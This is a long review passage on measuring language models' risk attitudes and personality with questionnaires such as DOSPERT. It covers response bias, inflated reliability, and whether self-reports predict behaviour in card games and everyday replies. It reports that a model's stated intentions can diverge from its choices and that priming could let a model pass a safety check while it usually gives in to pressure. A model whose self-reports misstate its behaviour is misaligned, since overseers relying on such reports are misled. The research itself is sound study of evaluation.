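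Sühr and colleagues had already measured this kind of bias in three models. They subtracted the average recoded answer on reverse-keyed items from the average answer on forward-keyed items. By the equations above, this difference equals 2b. It averaged close to zero in 1,015,342 people who had taken the same 50-item personality test online. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so b was about 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two on a five-point scale. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of the people.

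### Differences between 56 models

The 2026 study by Meyer and colleagues was much larger, with 56 models. Ten were proprietary, including Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok models, and the rest were open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Meyer and colleagues gave them all the same 300-item personality questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues had used, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. For risk, the human sample was Frey and colleagues' 1,507 participants.

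To find out whether traits or biases accounted for the differences between respondents, they correlated F with R. If respondents differ only in the trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation ρ is −1. If they differ only in bias, F and R rise and fall together, and ρ is +1. When both differ, the covariance of F and R is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. Leaving out random noise,

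ρ = (var(b) − var(θ)) / (var(b) + var(θ))

and solving for the bias's share of the variance gives

bias share = var(b) / (var(b) + var(θ)) = (1 + ρ) / 2

On the five personality traits, the bias share was 81% to 90% in the models and 9% to 16% in people. The correlation ρ was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the models and −0.7 to −0.8 for people. Models that agreed more with "extraverted" items generally agreed more with "introverted" ones too. Random noise pulls both sets of shares towards 50%, so if anything it makes the gap between models and people look smaller than it is.

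These shares describe differences between models, so they can miss a trait that all the models have in common. If every company trained its models to be equally agreeable, the trait would add nothing to the variance, and the bias share could be near 100% even though all the models were reliably agreeable. Something like this may be happening. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) tested 244 models and found that differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in Big Five scores. It also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuning moved scores towards socially desirable traits. A bias share of 81% to 90% is therefore strong evidence against ranking models by their scores, but weaker evidence against a claim about models in general, such as that they present themselves as cautious about cheating.

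Acquiescence, the habit of saying yes, does not fully explain the bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that it has an effect of around 10% in human surveys. Acquiescence would put all the models on the same side of zero, as it did the three that Sühr and colleagues tested, but in the larger panel some models answered too high and others too low. Each model's bias was stable in direction and size, so it isn't random noise. But it was more stable within a questionnaire than between a questionnaire and a behavioural task, so a researcher can't measure a model's bias on one instrument and subtract it from another.

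Meyer and colleagues also compared each respondent's profile on forward-keyed items with the one on reverse-keyed items. The comparison covered the five personality traits, seven subscales on impulsivity and sensation seeking, and two tasks with gambles. Their index of bias appears to run from 0, where the two kinds of item give the same score, to 1, where they give opposite extremes. If so, the invented model above would have an index of 0.5, since its two scores are 2 points apart on a scale 4 points wide.

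| Respondents or instruments | Average index of bias |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0.09 |
| Proprietary models | 0.23 |
| Open models | 0.48 |
| All models, personality questionnaire | 0.30 |
| All models, risk instruments | 0.51 |

Individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.99. Proprietary models came closest to the human figure, but Meyer and colleagues still describe Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 as substantially unstable.

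The 81% to 90% share comes from personality items alone, so the gap between personality and risk matters for DOSPERT. The larger bias on risk instruments suggests that the share for risk, if different, is more likely to be higher than lower, but this is not certain, because models might also differ more in their attitudes to risk. Models may show less bias on personality tests because they are familiar with them, and *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) warns that such familiarity can distort the answers.

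### How a bias produces a high alpha

A consistent bias makes a questionnaire look reliable. Suppose six forward-keyed items measure nothing at all, but respondents differ in how high they tend to answer. A respondent who answers high on one item will usually answer high on the other five. If the average correlation between items is 0.61, the formula for alpha gives

6 × 0.61 / (1 + 5 × 0.61) = 3.66 / 4.05 = 0.90

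Most psychologists would readily accept an alpha of 0.90. It is higher than any alpha Blais and Weber reported for English-speaking respondents on DOSPERT's six-item subscales.

Now suppose three of the six items are reverse-keyed and the respondents keep answering as before. After recoding, two items with the same key still correlate at 0.61, but two with opposite keys correlate at −0.61. Of the 15 pairs of items, six have the same key and nine have opposite keys, so the average correlation is (6 × 0.61 − 9 × 0.61) / 15, or about −0.12. Alpha falls from 0.90 to about −1.9, although the respondents are as consistent as before, because their habit now cancels out in the total score instead of adding up.

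Meyer and colleagues found that on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the correlation between items averaged 0.61 across models, and alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero and alpha turned negative, reaching −0.52 on one behavioural task. Across 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, so one could use that share to predict almost exactly how reliable an instrument would look for language models, without knowing what it was supposed to measure.

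The same correlation was −0.41 for people. Human answers were less consistent than the models' on forward-keyed instruments and much more consistent on balanced ones. The modest decline in human consistency may come from a small response bias, reverse-keyed items being slightly worse measures of the trait, or both.

The true uncertainty around the figure of −0.95 is probably greater than the published 95% interval of −0.98 to −0.90, because the 29 instruments include subscales of the same questionnaire and come from only 13 separate questionnaires and tasks. Instruments with many reverse-keyed items also differ from the rest in other ways. Five of them, for example, measure personality traits. The direct comparison of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items within one instrument avoids this problem and gives a result in the same direction.

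The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten prompting conditions that Meyer and colleagues tried. Small and large open models also gave nearly the same result. So although the most capable models are less biased, their bias still inflates reliability in the same way.

### Choices between gambles

Response bias can also distort the results of behavioural tasks. Switching the position of the risky option between questions does the same job as reverse-keying questionnaire items. Suppose a model always picks option A in a ten-question task. It looks like an extreme risk-seeker if A is the gamble in every question, but indifferent to risk if A is the gamble in only five.

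Many models behaved partly like this on the tasks with a fixed layout. Their choices looked consistent when the risky option stayed in one place, but not when it moved. Meyer and colleagues conclude that behavioural tasks were, if anything, more sensitive to response bias than questionnaires were.

However, that conclusion rests on only three tasks, and one of them, Decisions from Description, has a flaw. The position of the risky option changed along with whether the gambles involved gains or losses, so a model that treated gains and losses differently, as people often do, would appear to prefer a position. In the lottery task, the human participants saw the options in random order, while the models saw them in a fixed order. These details weaken the claim that tasks are worse than questionnaires, but they don't affect the main finding for questionnaires.

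### Agreement between repeated and reworded questions

Response bias also makes some common checks on a model's answers weaker than they seem. A model that strongly tends to choose high ratings will pass any test that repeats the question or rewords it without reversing its direction.

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared several models with people on repeated questions and on opposite statements. People's answers to opposite personality statements fell on the same side of the midpoint about 8% of the time. One model, Scout, answered repeated questions more consistently than people did, but it also endorsed opposite statements more often. Checking only repeated questions would make Scout look like a better respondent than people.

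*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) separated risk attitude from response bias in a setting closer to risk. It estimated each model's threshold for judging that it should act, with positive values meaning caution. At least 15 of the 16 models came out as cautious under each of five rephrasings that kept the question's direction, such as asking whether acting "makes sense". Three other rephrasings reversed the direction, so that caution called for the opposite answer. Seven models gave the same verdict under all three. Another four, including three Qwen3.5 models, switched from cautious to incautious every time, so their apparent caution was a bias toward one answer.

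The seven models that passed show that a model's answers can follow the content of a question about acting or holding back, even when that requires a different answer word. The five rephrasings alone would not have distinguished these models from the four that failed.

### What a DOSPERT total can and cannot show

DOSPERT has no reverse-keyed items, so p is 0 and every score is the trait plus the bias, θ + b. If a model averages 3 on the seven-point form, it may have a trait of 3 and no bias, a trait of 4 and a bias of −1, or a trait of 2 and a bias of +1. All three predict the same answers, so no statistical analysis of the 30 likelihood ratings can distinguish them. A high alpha doesn't help either, because DOSPERT's subscales, which make up six of the 29 instruments that Meyer and colleagues analysed, belong to the group on which bias inflated the models' consistency.

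The differences between domains may be more informative. If b is the same for every item, it cancels when one domain score is subtracted from another:

(θ₁ + b) − (θ₂ + b) = θ₁ − θ₂

This is an inference from the equation, and no published study has tested it on DOSPERT. If it holds, a constant bias cannot explain why the models Zeng and colleagues tested scored so much higher on social risks than on ethical ones. It also could not explain why Qwen2.5-7b scored 18 points higher on financial than on social risks while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28 points lower.

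The bias can fail to cancel, though. One reason is that answers can't go beyond the ends of the scale. If a model has traits of 4 for recreation and 1.5 for ethics, a bias of −1 should give scores of 3 and 0.5, but the lowest possible answer is 1, so the gap shrinks from 2.5 points to 2. Several models score at this minimum for ethical risks. The bias may also vary between domains. A model might give a default number more often when an item makes little sense for it, such as one about piloting a small plane. A tendency to use the extremes of the scale would also widen the differences between domains, and the equation has no term for it.

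Even a domain difference that these problems don't explain may not distinguish one model from another. Ethical risks had the lowest or joint-lowest score in all 12 models that Zeng and colleagues tested. This pattern depends on what the items say, but it may reflect only the common view that cheating is worse than bungee jumping.

There is good evidence outside risk that models can differ in more than their bias. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked ten open models to rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or moral each word is. With five repetitions, this produced 74.9 million ratings. They divided the variation into four parts:

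rating = overall average + word + model + (word × model) + noise

The "word" part of the variation covers what the models agree on, and the "model" part is a bias toward rating everything higher or lower. The interaction between word and model covers cases where one model repeatedly rates a particular word unusually high. It made up 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how strongly it is associated with a gender. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were also easier to predict from its own ratings on the other scales than from another model's ratings.

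Wulff worked on both studies, and their results are compatible. Overall scores combine models' biases with their traits, but patterns across many items can show differences that a constant bias would not produce. The interaction does not measure individuality alone, because a model that spreads its ratings more widely than the others would also contribute to it. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict a model's behavior. A similar analysis of DOSPERT would need several models, repeated answers and preferably far more than 30 items.

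### How far the evidence reaches

The most important limit is the choice of models, because the bias share depends on which models are in the panel. Half of the open models have no more than about 7.5 billion parameters, and a panel with many small, strongly biased models will have a large variance in b. The share might be much lower among leading proprietary models, whose bias is about half as large on average. But Meyer and colleagues tested only ten of these, too few to estimate the share well, and ran them under only one of the ten conditions.

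Testing the models without personas is reasonable for a question about the models themselves, and it explains much of the apparent conflict with Serapio-García and colleagues. Differences between prompts can reflect a portrayed trait even when differences between models reflect bias. The first finding is more relevant to whether a model can play a cautious investor, and the second to which of two models is more cautious.

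Sampling at temperature zero is a smaller concern. It could exaggerate a weak bias, but it is unlikely to have created the link between reverse-keyed items and apparent reliability, because that link also held when Meyer and colleagues used the answer probabilities.

A more serious objection is that models may misread reverse-keyed items. A model might answer "I seek out thrills" and "I avoid thrills" alike because both are about thrills, without having any preference for high numbers. This would count as bias in the equations. Leaving out the reversed personality items with a negation changed the correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items by at most 0.08, but a model can also misread an item without a negation. If models often misread items, "response bias" is the wrong name for part of what Meyer and colleagues measured. The scores still wouldn't be valid measures of risk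 attitude, since a model that ignores the direction of a question isn't reporting an attitude.

Researchers can also score reversed items incorrectly. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, corrected their earlier study of models as simulated employees by reversing the models' answers to 13 of its 68 items before comparing them with people's. The main conclusion held, but the ranking of the models changed. A scoring error like this is less likely to explain Meyer and colleagues' results, because their analysis found little bias in people's answers.

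Meyer and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a remedy that requires no new items: reversing the answer scale on half of the existing ones. On DOSPERT, 7 would mean "extremely likely" for three items in each domain and "extremely unlikely" for the other three. Reversing the scale for all the items is not enough, because each score then contains θ − b instead of θ + b, and θ and b still cannot be separated.

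For example, the remedy should work for a model with a trait of 3 and a bias of +1 towards high numbers on the seven-point scale. The model averages 4 on the ordinary items. On the reversed items its raw average is 8 − 3 + 1 = 6, which becomes 2 after recoding, and the mean of 4 and 2 is the correct 3. But the remedy fails if the bias is towards the word "likely" instead of high numbers. "Likely" goes with low numbers on the reversed items, so the bias lowers the raw average there from 5 to 4. Recoding leaves it at 4, so the overall mean is 4 and still includes the bias. Removing that kind of bias would require items with the opposite content, such as how likely the respondent is to turn down a bet at the races.

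## Do questionnaire scores predict how a model behaves in risky choices?

There is little evidence that questionnaire scores predict how much risk a language model will take. Apparently nobody has compared many models' DOSPERT scores with their choices in a separate task, which would be the most direct test. Most of the evidence comes from personality questionnaires. In those studies, broad traits such as conscientiousness hardly predicted how models played a card game. Questions about the game itself predicted their play somewhat better, but still weakly.

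### What a fair test needs

Researchers have to measure the behaviour separately from the questionnaire, ideally in a new conversation, because a questionnaire can influence a model's later choices in the same one. The two measures should also require different kinds of answer. Both DOSPERT and the Columbia Card Task are answered with a number (a rating from 1 to 7 and a number of cards), so a model that tends to choose high numbers would look like a risk-taker on both. Across many models, that tendency could produce a correlation even if neither measure reflected attitudes to risk.

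A score also has to vary between respondents to predict differences in their behaviour, and most of the models that Zeng and colleagues tested had nearly the same ethical score. A study can correlate scores with behaviour across models, to see whether models with higher scores take more risks, or across runs of one model, to see whether it acts more boldly than usual when it describes itself as bolder than usual. If a model's attitude is perfectly stable, the correlation across runs will be close to zero, because the differences between runs are only noise.

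The correlation between models' questionnaire scores and their behavior should be compared with the human one, which was 0.28 between DOSPERT's financial items and behavior in a card game. A study would need about 98 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of that size. With 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level. The threshold is 0.36 with 30 models and 0.26 with 56. A null result from a dozen models therefore can't rule out a relation as strong as the human one.

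### Tests that asked about risk

No published study appears to have correlated DOSPERT scores with behaviour in a separate task across language models. Zeng and colleagues compared the scores of 12 models but not their choices. In October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues gave four models DOSPERT, the Columbia Card Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. They were testing whether altering a model's activations would change all three measures, and four models are too few for a useful correlation. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models both DOSPERT and tasks with gambles, so suitable data may already exist, but their analysis focused on response bias.

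The most favourable result comes from *AI as Decision-Maker*, which used a much simpler self-report. It compared 30 models' one-word descriptions of their attitude to risk with how much they invested in hypothetical questions. Models that described themselves as more willing to take risks tended to invest more, and the relation remained significant after correcting for how often each model refused to answer. The attitude question listed its options in random order, so a preference for high numbers or for the first option is unlikely to explain this result.

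This is evidence that a model's self-description can carry information about its choices. But the models were instructed to answer the attitude question as investors, so the result may concern how each model plays an investor. Both measures were also about money, so the result doesn't show that a model's answers about motorcycles or tax returns would predict anything.

Gu, Wang and Han looked at the gap between general statements and particular choices. Economists call these stated and revealed preferences. For *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), they wrote 23 general questions, six of them about risk, and paired each with several concrete situations in which the model had to choose A or B. They put each general question in ten paraphrases to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle, such as avoiding risk. They then calculated how far that rate differed from the rate at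 which it chose in line with the principle:

deviation = |P(principle in context) − P(principle in general)|

A model that endorses caution in nine of ten paraphrases but picks the cautious option in half the situations has a deviation of 0.4. On the six risk questions, the average deviation was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question, GPT-4.1's deviation was 1.00, meaning its choices completely reversed its stated preference.

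These figures need some caution because two of the reported measures appear to conflict. Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if two sets of probabilities are identical. For one of Gemini's risk questions, the divergence is 0.000 but the deviation is 0.312. Perhaps the model was bolder than its stated principle in some situations and more cautious in others, and these differences cancelled out in the divergence but not in the deviation.

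Stated preferences can still predict which models choose more cautiously despite a gap of this kind. Suppose three models endorse caution 90%, 70% and 50% of the time and choose cautiously 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. Each has a deviation of 0.3, but ranking them by stated preference gives the same order as ranking them by their choices. Some of the gap is also reasonable, since an investor who generally prefers safety may still accept an unusually good gamble. The study shows that a model's general statements are a poor guide to its particular choices, but it doesn't establish whether a model that sounds more cautious than another also chooses more cautiously.

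Models' risk-taking seems consistent enough for a questionnaire to predict. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tested models on three tasks: steering a drone, allocating care to patients and choosing investments. Most of the models kept their rank in risk-taking across the tasks. A good questionnaire should be able to recover that ranking, but the study compared the models' choices only with their choices in other tasks, not with questionnaire scores.

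### Personality traits and a card game

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether broad personality traits predict what models do. Twelve instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several from the Llama and Qwen families, answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The study did not include a risk questionnaire. The models then did tasks on risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and giving in to other people's opinions.

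To measure risk-taking, the researchers adapted the version of the Columbia Card Task in which the player states in advance how many cards to turn over. The prompt described 32 cards, including how many were good or bad and what each was worth.

The prompt also told the model that its goal was to "maximize total points", which makes the number of cards partly a test of arithmetic. Suppose 31 cards are worth 10 points each and the remaining one costs 250. After k good cards, the next card has a 1 in 32 − k chance of being the bad one, so its average value is

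(10 × (31 − k) − 250) / (32 − k)

The expected gain from turning over another card is positive for the first six cards and zero for the seventh, so a player who wants the highest average score should turn over six or seven. Planning to turn over 16 would lose 7.5 points on average. An answer of 16 may reflect a preference for risk, or the model may have picked the middle of the range without calculating. If models differ in how well they do this calculation, no measure of attitude will predict their answers closely.

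Han and colleagues used human studies to predict whether five of the six traits would raise or lower risk-taking. People who are more open or extraverted tend to take more risks, and people who are more conscientious, agreeable or self-regulated tend to take fewer. The table shows the estimated effect of each trait on the models' risk-taking.

| Trait | Expected direction | All 12 models | Six small models | Six large models |
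|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | more risk | −0.43 | −0.66 | 1.51 |
| Conscientiousness | less risk | 0.76 | −0.31 | 3.54 |
| Extraversion | more risk | −0.66 | −1.89 | 1.05 |
| Agreeableness | less risk | −0.96 | −0.13 | −2.15 |
| Self-regulation | less risk | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Neuroticism | unclear | −0.79 | −0.32 | 0.01 |

None of these effects is significant at the 5% level. Across all 12 models, only the effect of agreeableness has the expected sign. Among the large models, four of the five effects have the expected sign, but if each sign were decided by a coin toss, at least four would match 19% of the time.

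The results for the other tasks were similar. About 24% of the relations between traits and tasks were significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with 50% by chance. Chance alone should make only about 5% significant, so the models' answers and behaviour may well have been related, but the human findings did not help predict the direction. The larger models did best. 82% of Qwen3-235B's results ran in the expected direction, compared with 68% of GPT-4o's and 64% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, though only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance.

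The design made a relation hard to find. Each model answered under 27 conditions, which combined three temperatures, three repetitions and three system prompts (an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions"). Little in these conditions would make a model more or less cautious, so most of the variation within a model was probably noise.

A second experiment by Han and colleagues avoids this weakness. They told the models to play someone with strong self-regulation, using three styles of prompt. The models' self-regulation scores rose significantly with all three, but the number of cards they turned over did not reliably differ from when they had no persona. This is better evidence against the questionnaire than the correlations are, because the self-reports varied a great deal without a reliable change in behaviour. However, self-regulation is only indirectly related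 to risk, and a persona prompt that asked for recklessness might have had more effect.

### Intentions about the game itself

Broad traits predict specific behaviour poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. In June 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues, whose team included most of the previous study's researchers, therefore compared the Big Five with more specific questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991. In this theory, a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and the control they think they have. Intention predicts behaviour with a correlation of about 0.47 in human studies.

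A Big Five item might read "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The corresponding intention item is about a specific situation: "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." The intention items are more closely related to risk than the Big Five items are, but they cover only one game, so they aren't a risk-attitude questionnaire like DOSPERT.

The study covered 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, and four tasks. Besides playing the card game, the models answered moral dilemmas before and after hearing a contrary opinion, rated their confidence in factual answers, and sorted words in a test of implicit bias. For each task, the researchers wrote questions about two policies, which in the card game were avoiding losses and seeking gains. Each model answered the questions about each policy under 27 combinations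 of temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 observations per model and task.

The behaviour score measured how well the model's choices fitted the policy in the questionnaire. For example, a model might rate its intention to avoid losses at 4.5 out of 5 and its intention to seek gains at 2, then turn over five cards both times. Five cards fit the first policy well and the second badly, so the higher rating goes with the better fit and the correlation is positive. A model can therefore show a positive correlation even if it always plays the same way, provided it endorses the policy that matches its play.

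The table gives the average correlation within each model. The last two columns show how well self-reports, and separately behaviour, correlated between the two kinds of session.

| Task | Self-report | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of self-report | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Giving in to another opinion | intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
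| Honesty about confidence | attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Implicit bias | intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Excluding implicit bias, which the theory is not meant to cover, the average correlation within the same conversation was 0.40, close to the human figure. Big Five scores were much weaker predictors. Their best average correlations on the other three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, and none was distinguishable from zero. Three of the 88 correlations for individual models were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance.

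The comparison somewhat favours the specific questions, because their wording and the behaviour score both changed with the policy. The Big Five items mentioned no policy, so they could not benefit from the kind of match shown in the example above. Kocielnik and colleagues chose this design deliberately because, in their view, specificity was what they were testing. In the card game, the specific questions had only a small advantage of 0.16.

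The card game had the weakest positive relation of the four tasks. The correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.12 when the researchers moved the game to a separate conversation, but the drop was not statistically significant (95% interval for the drop: −0.06 to 0.26). The true effect could be anything from no change to the loss of the whole relation.

The correlation is weak partly because the measures are unstable. If we treat the two stability figures for the card game as rough reliabilities, the correlation could not exceed √(0.23 × 0.41), or about 0.31, even if intention and behaviour were perfectly related. The 0.12 looks less negligible beside that limit. But the questionnaire still doesn't provide a dependable forecast, because the model's stated intentions change too much between conversations.

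One check supports the card-game result. For each combination of settings, Kocielnik and colleagues compared the difference between a model's answers about the two policies with the difference in the number of cards. Using differences cancels out any constant tendency to answer high. The correlation rose to 0.46, so that tendency did not create the relation. However, the answers and choices came from the same conversation, so the check can't show that the relation would survive if the questionnaire were not in the model's context.

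The study also compared models with each other. On average, models with higher neuroticism scores turned over fewer cards, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63 in the expected direction (p = 0.003). Such a relation would help a buyer choose between two models, but this one rests on only 11 models and needs replication with more. It was also one of eight such coefficients, and another was significant in the opposite direction to the one expected. The earlier study by Han and colleagues had listed the expected effect of neuroticism on risk as unclear, so the result counts as a successful prediction only if it is judged by the direction predicted in the later paper.

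### Shared cause and priming

A model's questionnaire answers can match its behaviour for two reasons. The two may share a cause. For instance, training might make a model cautious in general, which would affect both its answers and the number of cards it turns over in a card game. Alternatively, the questionnaire may prime the behaviour, so that the model plays carefully because questions about careful play, and its own answers to them, are in its context.

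| | Shared cause | Priming |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the agreement | a tendency already in the model | the questionnaire and the model's answers |
| After a switch to a new conversation | the relation survives | the relation disappears |
| Use as a forecast | possible | none |

A questionnaire can forecast what a model does in deployment only if the same cause shapes both its answers and its behavior. If a model's caution comes from having a completed DOSPERT form in the chat, that caution will be missing when a bank's customers ask for investment advice, because they won't paste in the form first.

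Priming gave misleading results in the test with moral dilemmas. Several models almost never gave in to the contrary opinion after answering questions about keeping to an independent judgment, but gave in 75% to 100% of the time in a separate conversation. For Qwen3-235B, the correlation between its behaviour in the two kinds of session was −0.96. A safety check with the questions and the test in the same conversation would have passed a model that usually gives in.

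On implicit bias, where priming had almost no effect, the models' stated intentions still correlated negatively with their behavior when the two were measured in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing it more. A simpler explanation is that the models endorsed the unbiased policy but still made stereotyped associations, which would be scored as a negative correlation. Under either explanation, taking the self-reports at face value would have led to the wrong conclusion.

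The card game falls between these cases. The correlation of 0.12 in separate conversations is compatible with a weak shared cause. It could also reflect the experiment's settings, because the two conversations in each pair had the same system prompt, temperature and seed. A system prompt that made a model slightly more careful would affect both its answers and its play, but this shared cause would disappear if a company wrote a different system prompt.

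Across the four tasks combined, only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66), kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. The correlation for Qwen3-235B, the most promising model in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. So an evaluator could not assume that a questionnaire that works for one model will work for another.

Persona prompts didn't help self-reports predict behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the tests with 30 detailed character descriptions in place of the variations in settings. The models' self-reports generally became more stable across conversations, and in half of the comparisons they also became more varied. Both changes should have made a relation between self-reports and behavior easier to detect, but no additional model showed one, and the relation in the card game did not change significantly. This matches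 the earlier finding with the self-regulation persona that a character description changes a model's self-description more readily than its choices.

### Questionnaires and everyday replies

Card games are unlike most of what language models do. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025; not the team that simulated lottery choices in four cities) compared questionnaire answers with behavior closer to ordinary use. They tested eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families with two questionnaires on values, such as security and power, and two on the Big Five personality traits. None of the four questionnaires measures risk attitude.

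To measure behaviour, the researchers used 104 real questions and dilemmas from chat logs and advice forums, each with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking. The researchers tagged a reply with a value if people who scored high on that value tended to identify with the reply. To score a model on a value, they summed the log probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in each tagged reply, then averaged these sums within each situation and then across situations.

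The researchers then ranked the values or traits within each model and checked whether the questionnaire and the reply probabilities put them in the same order.

| | Two questionnaires with each other | Longer questionnaire with replies | Shorter questionnaire with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten values | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Big Five traits | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The two questionnaires in each pair agreed well with each other but poorly with the replies. For people, questionnaire scores did help predict which replies they would identify with, even when their data was not used in the tagging. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the longer Big Five questionnaire, the correlation was 0.90 for Qwen3-235B and −0.50 for the larger Gemma model, though a ranking of only five traits is a very rough measure.

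Song and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to transparent items, whose wording reveals what they measure. An item about having "a forgiving nature", for example, obviously measures agreeableness. When they asked the models whether an item measured a given trait or value, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.09 for the everyday replies. A model that recognises the trait can answer all the items on it similarly, and can also give the answers its training has made desirable. The questionnaire profiles did favour attractive qualities such as benevolence over power and neuroticism.

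To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote 84 items so that the trait was harder to spot. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The Big Five traits then explained 24% of the variation in answers, down from 49%. For values, the share fell from 53% to 43%, a change that was not statistically significant. Agreement with the everyday replies rose on average for both traits and values. Transparent wording therefore seems to explain part of the models' consistency on personality questionnaires, though the rewritten items may also have been slightly worse measures of the traits.

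The reply scores are also flawed, because the probability of a long text depends mostly on its length and wording. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 50-token reply scores −50 and a 60-token reply −60, so the shorter reply is about 22,000 times more probable, whatever values it expresses. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with scores per token, and the gap between questionnaires and replies remained. But replies tagged with the same trait still received no more similar scores than replies chosen at random. This may mean, as they argue, that the models have no stable disposition of the kind the questionnaires describe. It may also mean that the reply scores are too noisy to detect one, in which case they would correlate weakly even with an excellent questionnaire.

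DOSPERT's items are more concrete than those in a Big Five questionnaire because they describe activities and avoid words like "cautious". But the desirable answer is still obvious for most of the ethical and health items. If this is the main problem, the recreational and financial scores should predict behaviour better than the ethical and health scores. The missing study across models could test this.

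## When a model's risk-taking is changed, do its questionnaire answers change too?

A model's questionnaire answers sometimes change with its risk-taking. When researchers trained models to take more or less risk with money, the models' answers to questions about financial risk generally moved in the same direction. But when researchers altered models' internal activations directly, they could change either the answers or the choices without changing the other.

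### Why change the model?

A correlation between questionnaire answers and risk-taking is hard to detect within one model, because its attitude to risk may barely vary from run to run. Different models vary more, but they also differ in size, training data and response bias. Changing a single model's risk-taking creates the variation while holding most of these other differences fixed.

Changing a model's risk-taking also tests whether its self-report depends on the thing it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires this dependence for genuine introspection. A model may correctly call itself a transformer only because it was trained to. Similarly, a cautious model may have learned to give cautious answers to DOSPERT. Its score would then be accurate, but it would stay the same if the model started taking more risks.

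In some settings, models' self-reports can change when the models are changed. Binder, Chua and colleagues (*Looking Inward*, 2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour, and the predictions adapted when the researchers changed that behaviour. Lindsey added the activation pattern of a concept, such as text in capitals, to Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. The best two, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Neither study concerned risk, and the models given DOSPERT have not been trained to predict their own behaviour.

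A researcher can change a model's choices and see whether its questionnaire answers change too, or do the reverse. A company that uses DOSPERT to check a model for recklessness will miss a change in behaviour if the answers don't change with it. If the answers can also change while the choices stay the same, the company will get false alarms.

Even if a model's answers and choices change together, the changes may not share a cause, because training can alter a model's tone, its judgement of danger and its preference for high numbers at once.

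### Training on lottery choices

Betley, Bao and colleagues reported in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) that models given further training (fine-tuned) on risky choices can come to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Kocielnik and colleagues read this as a sign that training can strengthen a weak link between a model's self-reports and its behavior.

Wang, Li and Chen ran a similar test with DOSPERT itself. They generated pairs of lotteries and used the CRRA utility function, with random noise, to calculate which lottery in each pair an imaginary decision-maker would choose. They then trained models on these choices with direct preference optimisation, which makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

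They used three values of the risk-aversion parameter γ: −5, 0.71 and 1. A decision-maker with γ = −5 is strongly risk-seeking and values an even chance of $100 or $200 as much as a certain $179. With γ at 0.71 or 1, the decision-maker is mildly risk-averse and values the same gamble at about $144 or $141, respectively. On new pairs of lotteries, the retrained versions of Qwen2.5-7B picked the option their target decision-maker would choose between 89.5% and 93.7% of the time.

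Wang, Li and Chen then gave DOSPERT to the original Qwen2.5-7B and the three retrained versions. The version trained to seek risk scored highest for financial risk-taking and rated the activities as less risky than the other three models did. Differences in the other four domains were smaller, as they should be on a domain-specific questionnaire after training on money alone.

A habit of giving high answers cannot explain this pattern, because it would have raised the risk ratings too. The training answers were also letters, so the training did not directly reward high numbers. However, the lower risk ratings leave it unclear what the model learned, since someone who thinks an activity is safe may be willing to do it without any taste for danger. The lotteries stated every probability, so the training rewarded a taste for risk, yet the risk ratings also fell.

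The evidence is also limited, because it comes from one model and Wang, Li and Chen present the domain scores only as plots, without intervals. They give exact figures for the Grable and Lytton scale, which they repeated with neutral prompts on all six of their models.

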